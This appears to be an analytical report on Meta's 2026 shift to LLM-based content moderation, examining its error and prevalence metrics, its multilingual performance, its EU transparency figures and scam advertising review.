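An AI can make fewer mistakes overall and still do much worse on one kind of post. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 about scams and nudity and 100 about political posts. If an AI cut the 900 to 670 but doubled the 100 to 200, it would make 870 mistakes, or 13% fewer. But people who post mainly about politics would face about twice as many mistakes. Unless Meta weights mistakes by severity, deleting a joke also counts as much in the average as missing a threat to a child.

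*External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) examines how to run language models affordably in commercial use. In one task, a system sorted content into up to 94 moderation categories. When it looked up relevant rules and added them to the prompt, its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 82.1%. Its better handling of risky material outweighed a small increase in harmless content wrongly flagged, from 6.4% to 7.1%.

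In the same experiment, the system was 82.1% accurate, but its F1 score was only 50.2% when the researchers averaged the scores for each category, counting rare categories as much as common ones. This means that the system was still poor at many of the rarer categories. Hu also warned that a model's overall score does not show whether it tends to flag too much or too little. Meta would need to publish figures on wrongful removals and missed violations for each type of content before anyone could check its averages for weak spots.

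### Meta's promise and the complaints about metrics

In March, Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology had consistently performed better than its existing systems "in all of our tests". An average improvement of 13% does not show that Meta met this condition, because a system can improve on average and still fail some tests. Meta may have met it by deploying AI only for the types of content where it passed, but it has not published a list of those types.

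By June, LLMs had replaced half of all human review requests, and some employees thought the rollout was going too fast. They told the *Financial Times* that Meta lacked adequate metrics to judge the models' performance, and that the models were blocking or hiding harmless content. An insider also complained of too little oversight. Meta rejected the criticism, but heise's summary includes no detailed reply.

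The employees' examples of harmless posts do not contradict Meta's averages, because a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes still makes many. Their complaint about metrics is more serious. If it is accurate, Meta may not know how well the models perform on some of the content they now handle, regardless of how they did in tests before deployment. The employees spoke anonymously and may not have known about every measurement in a company of Meta's size. Meta has the data to settle the matter but has published only the two averages.

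### Outside checks and comparable tests

Nobody outside Meta has published a replication of these results. Soon after the announcement, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs, including Aswad and Carozza, responded in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the potential benefits of the new systems but urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), which would make an outside assessment possible. They particularly wanted to know how the models performed in different cultures and in conflict zones.

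The Board has since had closer access to the systems than any other outside body known to have examined them. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, disclosed that the Board had early, confidential access to Meta's deployment and was preparing a report. It invited public comment on how to test and audit LLMs and how they compare with classifiers and human reviewers. Meta funds the Board, and the confidentiality may limit what the Board can publish, but its report could at least establish who the human reviewers in Meta's tests were.

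Later that month the Oversight Board (2026), writing about elections, complained that Meta often cited "broad activity metrics", such as the number of accounts removed, but had no public measures of how effective its enforcement was or where it failed. The Board had asked for such measures after Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The figure of 5,000 login scams a day is also an activity metric, with no indication of how many scams Meta missed.

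Researchers outside Meta have run comparable tests, with less favourable results for AI. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared human reviewers with AI models that can process images and video. The task was brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from unsuitable content. The reviewers were more accurate overall, especially in complex cases that depended on context. Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded the reviewers' recall in two categories, one of them content for children, but OpenAI's GPT-4o was better at avoiding false positives. The researchers suggested using AI as a first filter and having people check its decisions.

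Those models are well over a year old, and brand safety rules differ from Meta's. But the comparison shows that an AI can find at least as many violations as people without being the better moderator. Meta's claim to have improved on both measures at once would therefore matter if outsiders could confirm it.

A more recent study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), tested software on tweets in several languages. No threshold produced both high precision and high recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was not trained for the task, caught most of the hate speech only when it also flagged a very large amount of other material. Many of the errors involved crude or aggressive tweets that did not attack a protected group, which made up 38% of the tweets the software ranked as most hateful.

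Meta trains its models on its own reviewers' decisions, so they should do better than GPT-5.1 without that training. Hate speech may also be harder to judge than the scams and solicitation Meta chose as examples, and Meta has not published a separate test result for it. The study's models were still useful for deciding which tweets people should check first, since they consistently ranked hateful tweets near the top. In a simulation of AI and reviewers working together, about 1,000 moderators were enough to substantially reduce users' exposure to hate speech in German. Arabic required at least ten times as many for a similar reduction.

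## What Meta's published error and prevalence figures show

Meta published its test results without sample sizes or methods, but its regular enforcement reports include estimates that cover everything it removes. It first released worldwide precision figures in December 2025, shortly before it began deploying LLMs for enforcement, so a few figures are now available from before and after the change. The share of mistaken removals fell from just under 13% to about 8% on Instagram and barely changed on Facebook. Users saw less nudity on Facebook and more violent content on both platforms.

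### How Meta counts its mistakes

Meta estimates precision from a sample of its enforcement actions. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate, so Meta's method produces a range, such as 98% to 99%, with 95% confidence. If Meta drew 100 samples and calculated a range from each, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true value.

Meta gives its worldwide results without uncertainty ranges or sample sizes. If it checked a simple random sample of 1,000 removals, an estimate of 91% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Meta acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions.

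To estimate the number of false positives, Meta works out the mistakes for each type of violation and adds them up:

false positives = sum over violation types of (removals × (1 − precision))

Here is an example with invented figures for two types.

| | Removals | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 200 million | 98% | 4 million |
| Violence and incitement | 8 million | 80% | 1.6 million |
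| Both | 208 million | 97.3% | 5.6 million |

Applying the overall precision of 97.3% to the violence removals would give about 0.2 million mistakes instead of 1.6 million. One in five of those removals is wrong, but the overall figure hides this because spam dominates the average. Meta gives the same reason for measuring each type separately. However, when it has too few samples of one type, it uses the precision of a broader group. Using 97.3% for violence in this example would undercount mistakes by 1.4 million.

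Overall precision also depends on how much spam there is. If spam removals fell to 100 million, overall precision would drop to 96.7%, even though Meta judged both types exactly as well as before. But the number of legitimate posts removed by mistake would also fall, from 5.6 million to 3.6 million.

### Precision since the third quarter of 2025

| Period | Facebook precision | Instagram precision | False positives |
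|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Over 90% | Over 87% | Over 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Little changed | Little changed | More than doubled for a short time because of a bug |
| End of first half of 2026 | About 91% | About 92% | No count in Meta's overview |

In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale relays the third-quarter false positive counts from Meta's report. They add up to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day. Meta instead emphasized that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts. Both figures are accurate, but nearly all posts are harmless and at little risk of removal, so the percentage would be tiny however badly Meta judged the suspicious ones.

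Meta disclosed the bug in one clause of its March 2026 report, saying that false positives had increased by "over 100%" during "a very brief period" of the fourth quarter. It did not give the number of posts, the length of the period or the kind of content affected. If mistakes on both platforms had doubled from the third-quarter rate for a week, Meta would have wrongly removed about four million extra items. That would add only about 8% to the quarter's total, so a serious failure lasting a few days can barely change a quarterly average.

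By the end of June 2026, Meta put precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Facebook's figure may have risen by only a few tenths of a point, since the earlier "over 90%" might have meant 90.8%. Instagram's improvement of up to five points is too large to be sampling error unless Meta checked only a few hundred removals. If the number of removals stayed the same, a five-point improvement would mean almost 40% fewer mistakes.

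Meta described its mistake rate as steady in the fourth quarter of 2025, so most of Instagram's improvement probably came in 2026, when Meta was deploying LLMs. The timing fits Meta's case for the new systems, but Meta has not published separate precision figures for removals by LLMs, older software and people. A change in the mix of violations could also have raised average precision.

### Less nudity, more violent content

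Unlike precision, prevalence also reflects the violations that Meta missed. Meta reported these changes:

| Share of views | Third quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity, Facebook | Little different | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Adult nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Little changed |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
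| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | Little different | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta credited the fall in nudity on Facebook to "deploying LLMs to close enforcement gaps". The fall was about three views in every 10,000, or more than a quarter of the earlier level. It is the only published change in what users see that Meta attributes directly to LLMs.

Meta blamed the rise in violent content on "real world events", which it did not name. Wars and attacks produce a lot of graphic footage, and the similar rise on both platforms suggests a common cause. But when violent content fell on Facebook in late 2025, Meta credited adjustments to its detection software. The 2026 rise returned violent content on Facebook almost exactly to its level before those adjustments, so the software may have become less effective. The increase since the first quarter of 2025 is much larger. Violent content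 then accounted for about 0.09% of views on Facebook, less than half its share in mid-2026, although changes in labelling explain some of the difference.

### Whether LLMs caused the changes

Meta's reports compare one period with another, without a control group. To isolate the effect of LLMs, Meta could have left a random sample of posts under the older system and compared the results over the same months. Introducing the LLMs at different times in different countries would also help. If nudity fell in each country soon after Meta introduced them there, and not before, outside events would be an unlikely explanation.

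Instagram is a rough comparison, because Meta reported no similar fall in nudity there. This difference supports Meta's explanation if it used the LLMs for nudity only on Facebook, but weakens it if Meta used them on both platforms. Meta has not said which.

Even if the LLMs did reduce nudity, they may have removed more harmless pictures in the process. Facebook's overall precision held steady, but nudity is only one part of that average, so Meta would need to publish its nudity precision for both periods to rule this out. Still, the 2026 results are more encouraging than those of 2025, when Meta reduced its mistakes partly by removing much less, because removing less nudity would not normally reduce the amount people see.

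Changes in labelling are another possible cause. Stricter labellers find more violations in the sample of views, which raises prevalence, and agree with more of Meta's removals, which raises precision. Meta attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 to changes in measurement. It gave reviewer training and new procedures as the main reason for several increases in the third quarter and for Instagram's nudity increase in the fourth. Precision was steady in the fourth quarter, so stricter labelling probably explains little of Instagram's later improvement.

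### When AI does the measuring

Meta said in March 2026 that its "next reports" would reflect its use of AI to measure prevalence. AI therefore probably helped produce the prevalence figures in the next report, which covered the first half of 2026, though Meta's overview of that report does not confirm this. If the method did change, the fall in the prevalence of nudity is the difference between a figure from human labellers and one that came at least partly from AI.

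The image-sharing network Pinterest describes such a system in detail in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The company uses it to estimate prevalence every day. Software picks a sample that favours widely viewed and suspicious posts, because a random one would contain very few violations, and then corrects for the imbalance. For example, if one post was ten times as likely as another to enter the sample, each of its views counts for a tenth as much. Facebook has released a similar sampling tool.

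An LLM then labels the sample. At Pinterest, this was about 15 times faster than human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much. With similar savings, Meta could label larger samples and detect changes sooner.

The drawback is that even a very accurate labeller can badly distort the prevalence of something rare. Dobi and colleagues give this formula:

measured prevalence = (r × p) + (f × (1 − p))

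Here *p* is the true prevalence, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly labels as violations. If true prevalence is 0.10%, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.10%, then 10,000 views include ten of violating content. The labeller finds nine of those and wrongly labels about ten harmless views as violations, so measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure.

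If a company knows both error rates, it can reverse the calculation:

corrected prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.10% again. But the company has to know the false positive rate very precisely, which requires people to check many harmless items.

The formula also shows that a change of labeller could produce the reported fall in nudity on Facebook even if actual prevalence stayed the same. If people wrongly labelled four harmless views in 10,000 as nudity and an AI wrongly labelled only one, measured prevalence would become more accurate and fall by 0.03 percentage points, the same as the reported fall. It would fall by a similar amount but become less accurate if the AI missed about three in ten of the violations people had been finding.

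A higher false positive rate would instead raise prevalence by almost the same number of percentage points on any platform. The prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 points on both Facebook and Instagram, although Facebook started from a much higher level. An AI labeller that made five more false positives per 10,000 views than people did would produce this pattern. So would graphic news footage that spread equally on both platforms. There is no direct evidence of a labelling error. Meta could settle the question by having people and AI label the same sample from one quarter and publishing both results.

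A harder problem arises if similar models both remove content and measure what is left. Suppose a million views would include 1,000 of nudity if Meta did nothing. Its model detects the images behind 700 of those views and removes them before anyone sees them. The other 300 are views of images the model cannot detect, so if the same model labels the sample used to measure prevalence, it will miss almost all the nudity in it. Measured prevalence would be close to zero, while the real figure was 0.03%. Testing the model on ordinary examples of nudity would not reveal the problem, because the images still on the platform are the ones it is worst at detecting.

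Pinterest guards against such errors by comparing the LLM's labels with those of experts and with the majority vote of three people before it uses a new measure. It then keeps checking random samples. When a figure jumps unexpectedly, the LLM labels the same items again, and experts examine the ones that contributed most to the jump. Meta did not say in March which model it would use for measurement or how people would check the model's labels.

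### Error rates in Meta's EU reports

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. For the first half of 2025, Meta used the "automation overturn rate", the share of items its software had acted on that Meta later restored. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) put the rate at 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined.

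Meta's worldwide precision figures imply that more than twice this share of removals were wrong later that year. Meta describes the overturn rate as only a rough indicator, since some restored items had not been removed by mistake and some mistakes are never reversed. Many users do not appeal. On Facebook in the EU, Meta received about 2.3 million complaints about content removals in that period, fewer than one for every ten removals.

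Overturn rates for ordinary posts were higher. On Facebook they ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and on Instagram they ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish (Meta, 2025). All of these are above the combined rate of 4.1%, probably because the combined rate also covers closed accounts. Meta closed 109 million Facebook accounts in the EU in those six months and restored fewer than 1% of them after a complaint. Many were presumably fake accounts whose creators opened new ones instead of complaining, so they lower the combined rate without showing that Meta judges posts well.

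The EU introduced a standard format for the second half of 2025, which asks for precision and recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for automated moderation:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99.8% | 99% |
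| YouTube, users' content | 86% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96% | 99.96% |

These figures include recall, which Meta leaves out of its worldwide reports. Taken at face value, they show that for every 100 violations, Facebook's software caught 52, missed 48 and made about two wrongful removals. Meta also reported accuracy that rounds to 100% for both platforms, but almost all of those correct decisions were to leave harmless posts alone.

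The comparison with other companies is unreliable, because recall depends heavily on how each company looks for the violations it missed. YouTube's figures show that its software caught almost every bad advertisement but almost no bad videos, and YouTube is very unlikely to have measured both by the same standard. Facebook's low recall may mean that Meta searched harder for missed violations than TikTok or X did.

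Meta's precision figures are also hard to reconcile. For overlapping months, Meta reported 97% precision for Instagram's automated moderation in the EU and just over 87% for all enforcement on Instagram worldwide. On Facebook the gap was about six points. The worldwide figures include human decisions, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the first half of 2025, software made 81% of Facebook's removals of ordinary content in the EU. If the same share applied worldwide and software was 96% precise everywhere, people would have to be wrong in more than a third of their removals to bring overall precision down to 90%.

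Meta's software may be less precise outside the EU, or Meta may define a mistake differently in the two reports. If every removal that Meta did not reverse counts as correct, an overturn rate of 4.1% gives a precision of about 96%, very close to the new EU figures. Meta may have calculated the EU figures this way, which would leave out mistakes that nobody appealed, or the match could be a coincidence.

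Trujillo and colleagues rated Meta's EU reports among the best of the eight platforms they examined. But they also found that Meta reported extensive automated moderation while marking no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database, which they considered a contradiction. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Meta filed 70% of the decisions it made on its own initiative on Facebook, and 49% on Instagram, under the category "other". That makes it difficult to find out which kinds of content the software judges badly.

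These EU figures mostly describe the systems Meta used before the March 2026 announcement. Meta has since published EU reports for the first half of 2026. Social Media Today (2026) covered their user numbers, staffing and reports of violations, but not their error rates. If LLMs are closing gaps in enforcement, Facebook's recall should have risen above 52% without a fall in precision, assuming Meta calculated both the same way as before.

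## Enforcement in more languages

In its March announcement, Meta wrote that the new systems could do everything in its list of test results "in languages spoken by 98% of people online". It had previously covered about 80 languages. On the companion page, Meta wrote more cautiously that the systems "cover" those languages. Neither page gives the number of languages or an accuracy figure for any of them.

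### What the 98% measures

The old figure is a number of languages and the new one is a share of people online, so the two cannot be compared. A few large languages account for most internet users, so 80 well-chosen languages could already have reached nearly everyone. The new systems would add three percentage points if those languages reached 95% of people online, or 13 points if they reached 85%.

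The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet (ITU, 2026). The gain would therefore be about 190 million people in the first case and 820 million in the second. The remaining 2% is about 126 million people, slightly more than the population of Japan.

Meta did not explain how it counted people who speak several languages. Someone who speaks Spanish and Quechua probably counts as covered because of the Spanish, even if they post only in Quechua. The percentage also gives little weight to languages whose speakers are mostly offline. In low-income countries, 32% of people use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries. About 200 million people came online in the past year, and the percentage will fall if many of the next newcomers speak languages Meta has not added.

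The number of languages a model covers doesn't measure its accuracy in them. A model that misjudged half of the Amharic posts it reviewed would still count as covering Amharic. Meta's human coverage could also be nominal. In its 2025 EU report, Meta said its reviewers worked in over 80 languages, but it listed one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish.

### Why models do better in some languages

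LLMs learn a language mainly from text written in it, and they have far more English to learn from than Amharic or Tagalog. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that multilingual models worked substantially better in English.

Labelled examples, which teach a model the limits of a rule, are even scarcer. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) collected existing sets of labelled posts to train models in Southeast Asian languages. The Tagalog set consisted of tweets about a Philippine election, which would teach a model little about other kinds of abuse. In the Indonesian set, only 1,457 of 10,535 posts were hateful.

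Models can also misjudge dialects of a widely spoken language. According to a 2019 study that Sabadin and colleagues describe, models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. People labelling example tweets marked fewer as offensive when the researchers told them which dialect each was probably in, so some of the bias came from the labellers.

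Many people mix two languages in one sentence or write a language in another script. Much informal Hindi online is in Latin letters, for example. When Sabadin and colleagues searched test sentences of this kind for offensive Hindi words, they found no matches because their word list was in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script.

Slang is often local and changes faster than training data. Some users also disguise words. In Mandarin, they can spell a word's sound in Latin letters or split a character into its parts. Meta says its new systems can adapt to regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji, but it has published no test of this in any language.

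### What carries over from one language to another

A model can apply some rules it learned in one language to text in another. An LLM converts text into long lists of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers even when they are in different languages. A model trained on English examples to flag a threat to burn down someone's house may therefore recognise the same threat in Swahili.

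This works only if the model was trained on enough Swahili to represent the sentence correctly. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that the human ratings used in safety training still come mostly from a few large languages, and that the benefits carry over unevenly to other languages.

Detection should also transfer between languages better for some violations than for others. Sabadin and colleagues argue that harmful behaviour, such as demanding money or asking a child to keep a secret, is much the same everywhere, while insulting vocabulary varies. They have not tested this, and all three have ties to a company that develops systems based on the idea. If they are right, Meta's claim about languages is more plausible for scams, which it stressed in March, than for hate speech.

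Adding training examples in the language itself can help a great deal. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) examined software that detects when an LLM has made something up. On one dataset, a detector trained only on English scored about 19% lower in German, 29% lower in Hindi, 26% lower in Bengali and 34% lower in Urdu. A detector trained on all the languages together scored within about three points of detectors trained on each language separately. Moderation is a different task, but the result suggests Meta would need at least some examples from every language it adds.

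However, more training does not always help. Ng and colleagues trained nine open models on several thousand labelled posts per language. Sealion's F1 score rose from 58 to 74 out of 100 in Tagalog, but Gemma's fell from 77 to 65 in Mandarin, perhaps because the training posts contained few of the disguised spellings used in the test.

A company can avoid some of this work by translating every post into English first, but translation can remove an insult. Some languages have a rude word for "you" that shows contempt, while English has only one word for "you". *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested how well models detect hateful memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and found that translation made every one of the models less accurate.

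Translation is still better than no method. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reported F1 scores of 87 for English tweets, 85 for Spanish and 81 for Urdu. The English and Spanish results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model.

### Tests of hate speech detection

The most encouraging recent results come from Ng and colleagues, who tested 12 models in eight languages of Southeast Asia and Singapore, using short sentences that were clearly either hateful or harmless. Translators adapted the sentences for each language with help from LLMs, and native speakers checked them. The table gives F1 scores for four of the models before any extra training. Singlish is a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

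| Language | OpenAI's o3 | Google's Gemini | Meta's Llama (8B) | Pangea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 89 | 85 | 65 | 68 |
| Vietnamese | 88 | 80 | 72 | 74 |
| Malay | 86 | 80 | 66 | 67 |
| Tamil | 86 | 81 | 59 | 57 |
| Mandarin | 83 | 75 | 62 | 67 |
| Singlish | 83 | 80 | 74 | 64 |
| Tagalog | 83 | 79 | 59 | 54 |
| Thai | 80 | 76 | 69 | 57 |

OpenAI's o3, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, did well in all eight languages. The small open models' scores varied much more. Pangea was weakest in Tagalog, which its developers had left out of its multilingual training.

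Even so, most models had trouble with sentences that quoted hateful words to condemn them, as the Danish bakery's post did. They also often flagged sentences that explicitly denied a hateful statement. About two-thirds of the test sentences were hateful, a far higher share than on Facebook, so the scores can't be used to estimate how many mistakes the models would make there. The researchers left out mixed-language sentences, which are common in the region.

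Sabadin and colleagues got worse results in October 2026 when they tested five open systems in 11 languages. Each system had to separate hateful sentences without slurs or swear words from harmless ones that resembled hate speech. The table shows the results for the two largest models, Qwen3Guard (eight billion parameters) and PolyGuard (seven billion).

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
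|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Of all the languages tested, Hindi had the fewest harmless sentences wrongly flagged by both models, but also the most hate speech missed, so false positives alone are a misleading measure of how well the models served Hindi speakers. PolyGuard made both kinds of mistake unusually often in Arabic, so Arabic speakers would lose more legitimate posts and get less protection than speakers of most other languages.

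A larger model did not solve the problem. The researchers measured how often a system gave a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The average for nine languages rose from 65% with the smallest version of Qwen3Guard to 81% with the version in the table, but Arabic rose only from 55% to 59%, and Hindi stayed at 54%. Native speakers judged the same sentences with 86% accuracy in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the sentences were not simply too ambiguous.

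This was a harsh test because these models are designed to check requests to chatbots, not posts on a social network, and the harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate speech. Some of the differences between languages may also come from how the sentences were written. But none of the 11 languages is among the most neglected, so the gaps could be wider in the languages Meta has added.

The two studies together suggest that the quality of moderation depends heavily on which model Meta uses. A model as capable as o3 can moderate reasonably well in languages with tens of millions of speakers. A small model, which costs much less to run on billions of posts, may work in English but fail in Arabic. Meta has not disclosed which models it uses for which languages.

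A specialised system sometimes does better than a general one. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation system for Singapore, where people mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its developers found that their first version, a small classifier, outperformed LLM-based tools on local posts. Building such a system requires local examples and people who understand them, which would be hard to arrange for every language Meta wants to cover.

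### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Before LLMs, Meta did little moderation in some languages, even in countries at risk of mass violence. A human rights assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded in 2018 that the company had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that, during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's algorithms had amplified content targeting Tigrayans and its systems had failed to detect and respond to it properly.

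Poynter (2025) cites a Harvard report that linked such failures to gaps in Burmese and Amharic moderation. Amharic has more than 57 million speakers, so companies can neglect even widely spoken languages.

The same place can also have both too little moderation and too much. AfriHate, a 2025 collection of hate speech data in 15 African languages, cites cases where companies left abuse up and others where they removed harmless posts for containing a certain word. It also reports that models' accuracy depended heavily on the language.

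These failures are a reason to want better software, because LLMs could give some protection to people who previously had almost none. But the failures also explain why people in the affected countries are concerned about Meta's plans. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argued in 2026 that cuts to safety teams could endanger the public in poorer countries, where online abuse had already led to offline persecution.

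### More capacity and complaints about nuance

Meta says it can increase the capacity of its systems "in any language based on need". This is believable if capacity means the number of posts reviewed. If violence breaks out in Ethiopia, Meta can give a model more computing power and review ten times as many Amharic posts almost at once, while hiring and training people would take months. But extra computing power does not by itself make the model better at Amharic, and if its error rate stays the same, it will also make ten times as many mistakes.

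Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees told *The Guardian* the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English. She does not name the languages or say how often this happened. Meta replied with its overall averages, which do not show how the systems perform in particular languages. If one language accounted for 1% of all mistakes and its mistakes doubled, the 13% reduction in mistakes would shrink only to about 12%.

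Meta and its employees could both be right. A mediocre model may be an improvement in a language that nobody was moderating, but it could make moderation worse in Arabic or Hindi, where it would replace people who know the language.

Meta's test for deployment, whether the system outperforms the company's existing methods, also offers less assurance in new languages. The test is easy to pass where Meta had hardly any methods, and the company may have had no experienced reviewers to compare the system with. Meta could hire native speakers for the tests, but it has not said whether it does.

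### The figures that would settle the question

To show that the systems work in a language, Meta would have to publish the share of removals that were wrong and the share of violations that the systems missed. It would also need to say how many posts it checked and whether native speakers labelled them. Separate figures for major dialects and for Hindi written in Latin letters would reveal problems that a single Hindi figure could hide.

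Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if the error rate is 10% in most languages, about 200 test cases per language are usually enough to detect one where it is 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. Smaller samples can be misleading. If a system worked equally well in ten languages, testing 100 cases in each would still produce an average gap of nine percentage points between the best and worst results by chance.

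Meta publishes nothing this detailed. It reports precision only worldwide, not by language. The Oversight Board once asked for figures on account restrictions by region and country. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta declared that recommendation complete, pointed to its EU reports and tied further detail to its "priorities and regional obligations". Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* also lists reports for India and South Korea, but a total for India cannot show whether a model works in Tamil.

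The EU reports come closest, because they give overturn rates for automated removals in each of the EU's 24 official languages. In the first half of 2025, before the LLM rollout, the rate for ordinary Facebook posts was 10.7% in English, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian. It was only 6.3% in Irish, but Meta listed no Irish-language reviewers, so the low rate may mean that few people appealed or that nobody could recognise the mistakes.

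These rates also leave out the violations that Meta's software missed. Comparing them with the 2026 rates could show whether LLMs have reduced reversals in European languages, but not how well LLMs work in Amharic or Burmese.

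## Scam advertising and the European Commission's findings

Many of the scams that Meta wants its new AI to stop reach users through advertisements that Meta sells. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has preliminarily found that Meta broke the DSA by failing to protect users from these scams. It published the finding on 3 December in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta rejects the finding. LLMs can improve detection, but the dispute is also about which advertisers Meta accepts and how certain it must be of fraud before it bans one.

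### How advertisement review differs from post review

Meta reviews advertisements before running them, so it can stop a scam before anyone sees it, whereas a post usually appears at once and Meta may remove it later. Meta also has more information about an advertisement, including the audience the advertiser has chosen and the page it links to, and can refuse to run it until the advertiser proves who they are. But Meta loses a sale when it rejects an advertisement, which gives it a reason to be lenient that it mostly lacks with hateful posts.

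The harmful part of a scam is often on a website outside Facebook that the scammer controls. The site can check where each visitor comes from, then show Meta's software a harmless shop and users a fake investment scheme, a trick known as cloaking. A scammer can also wait for approval and then change the page. Meta's *Circumventing systems* policy forbids advertisers from disguising an advertisement's content or landing page. No LLM can recognise the scam if it receives only the harmless page. Meta first has to obtain the page that users see, for example by visiting the site repeatedly from ordinary devices in the countries where the advertisement runs.

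### From submission to delivery

Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes the main checks. Reuters added details in late 2025 from internal Meta documents, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* contains the full articles. An advertisement goes through these stages:

1. The advertiser opens an account. For most advertisements, an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth are enough. Meta may demand more proof from advertisers who behave suspiciously or sell financial products, and cryptocurrency trading platforms need its written permission.
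2. The advertiser submits the advertisement. Software checks the text, images, video, target audience and landing page, usually within 24 hours, and people review some cases.
3. Meta also examines the advertiser's accounts and can bar them from advertising. Software estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud.
4. The advertisement competes in an auction for space in users' feeds. Suspected scammers whom Meta has not banned have to pay more to win.
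5. Meta's personalisation software chooses who sees the advertisement based on users' interests, so people who click on scams are likely to see more of them.
6. While the advertisement runs, users can report it and Meta can review it again.

The clearest use for LLMs is judging the advertisement and its landing page. In March 2026 Meta said its newer AI would look for links to imitation websites, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*. By August Meta had also introduced AI to block violating advertisements at upload, according to a statement in Engadget's *Meta apps displayed ads that contained AI-generated CSAM*. Meta does not appear to have said whether an LLM also estimates the probability of fraud.

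In October, Meta announced an LLM for "seemingly benign" advertisements that the company strongly suspects of covertly leading people to illegal content or harmful activity, according to MediaPost's *Meta* (2026). Meta presented the model as a way to find advertisements that lead to child abuse material. Such an advertisement might show an ordinary picture and invite people to join a chat group, so the model has to connect the picture with code words, the account or the destination. *Meta Deploys AI to Catch Facebook Ads Linked to Child Exploitation* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Meta was also testing its safety systems for weaknesses and ways to evade them.

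### Why removals do not show how much remains

Meta removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% before anyone reported them. Users reported the other 8%, nearly 13 million advertisements, before Meta removed them. Users may also have seen some of the unreported advertisements, since most people scroll past a suspicious advertisement without reporting it.

Like the proactive rate for hate speech, these figures leave out whatever Meta missed. With 159 million scam advertisements removed, 41 million got through if scammers submitted 200 million, and 841 million did if they submitted a billion. Removals also rise when a banned scammer opens a new account and submits the same advertisement again. A company that kept scammers from opening accounts might remove fewer advertisements and still protect its users better.

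Meta has not published a prevalence figure for scam advertisements, although it promised in March 2026 to provide more comprehensive data on fraud. The closest figure is a 7% fall in views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations, which Meta reported after a wider test of its new AI. This is a better measure than removals because it reflects what users saw, but it combines scams with other violations, and Meta did not give the starting level.

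Meta's platforms showed users an estimated 15 billion scam advertisements a day with clear signs of fraud, according to an internal document from December 2024 reported by Reuters. If that figure still held before a 7% fall, about 14 billion a day would remain. These figures count views, and one advertisement can be viewed millions of times, so they cannot be compared with the 159 million removals.

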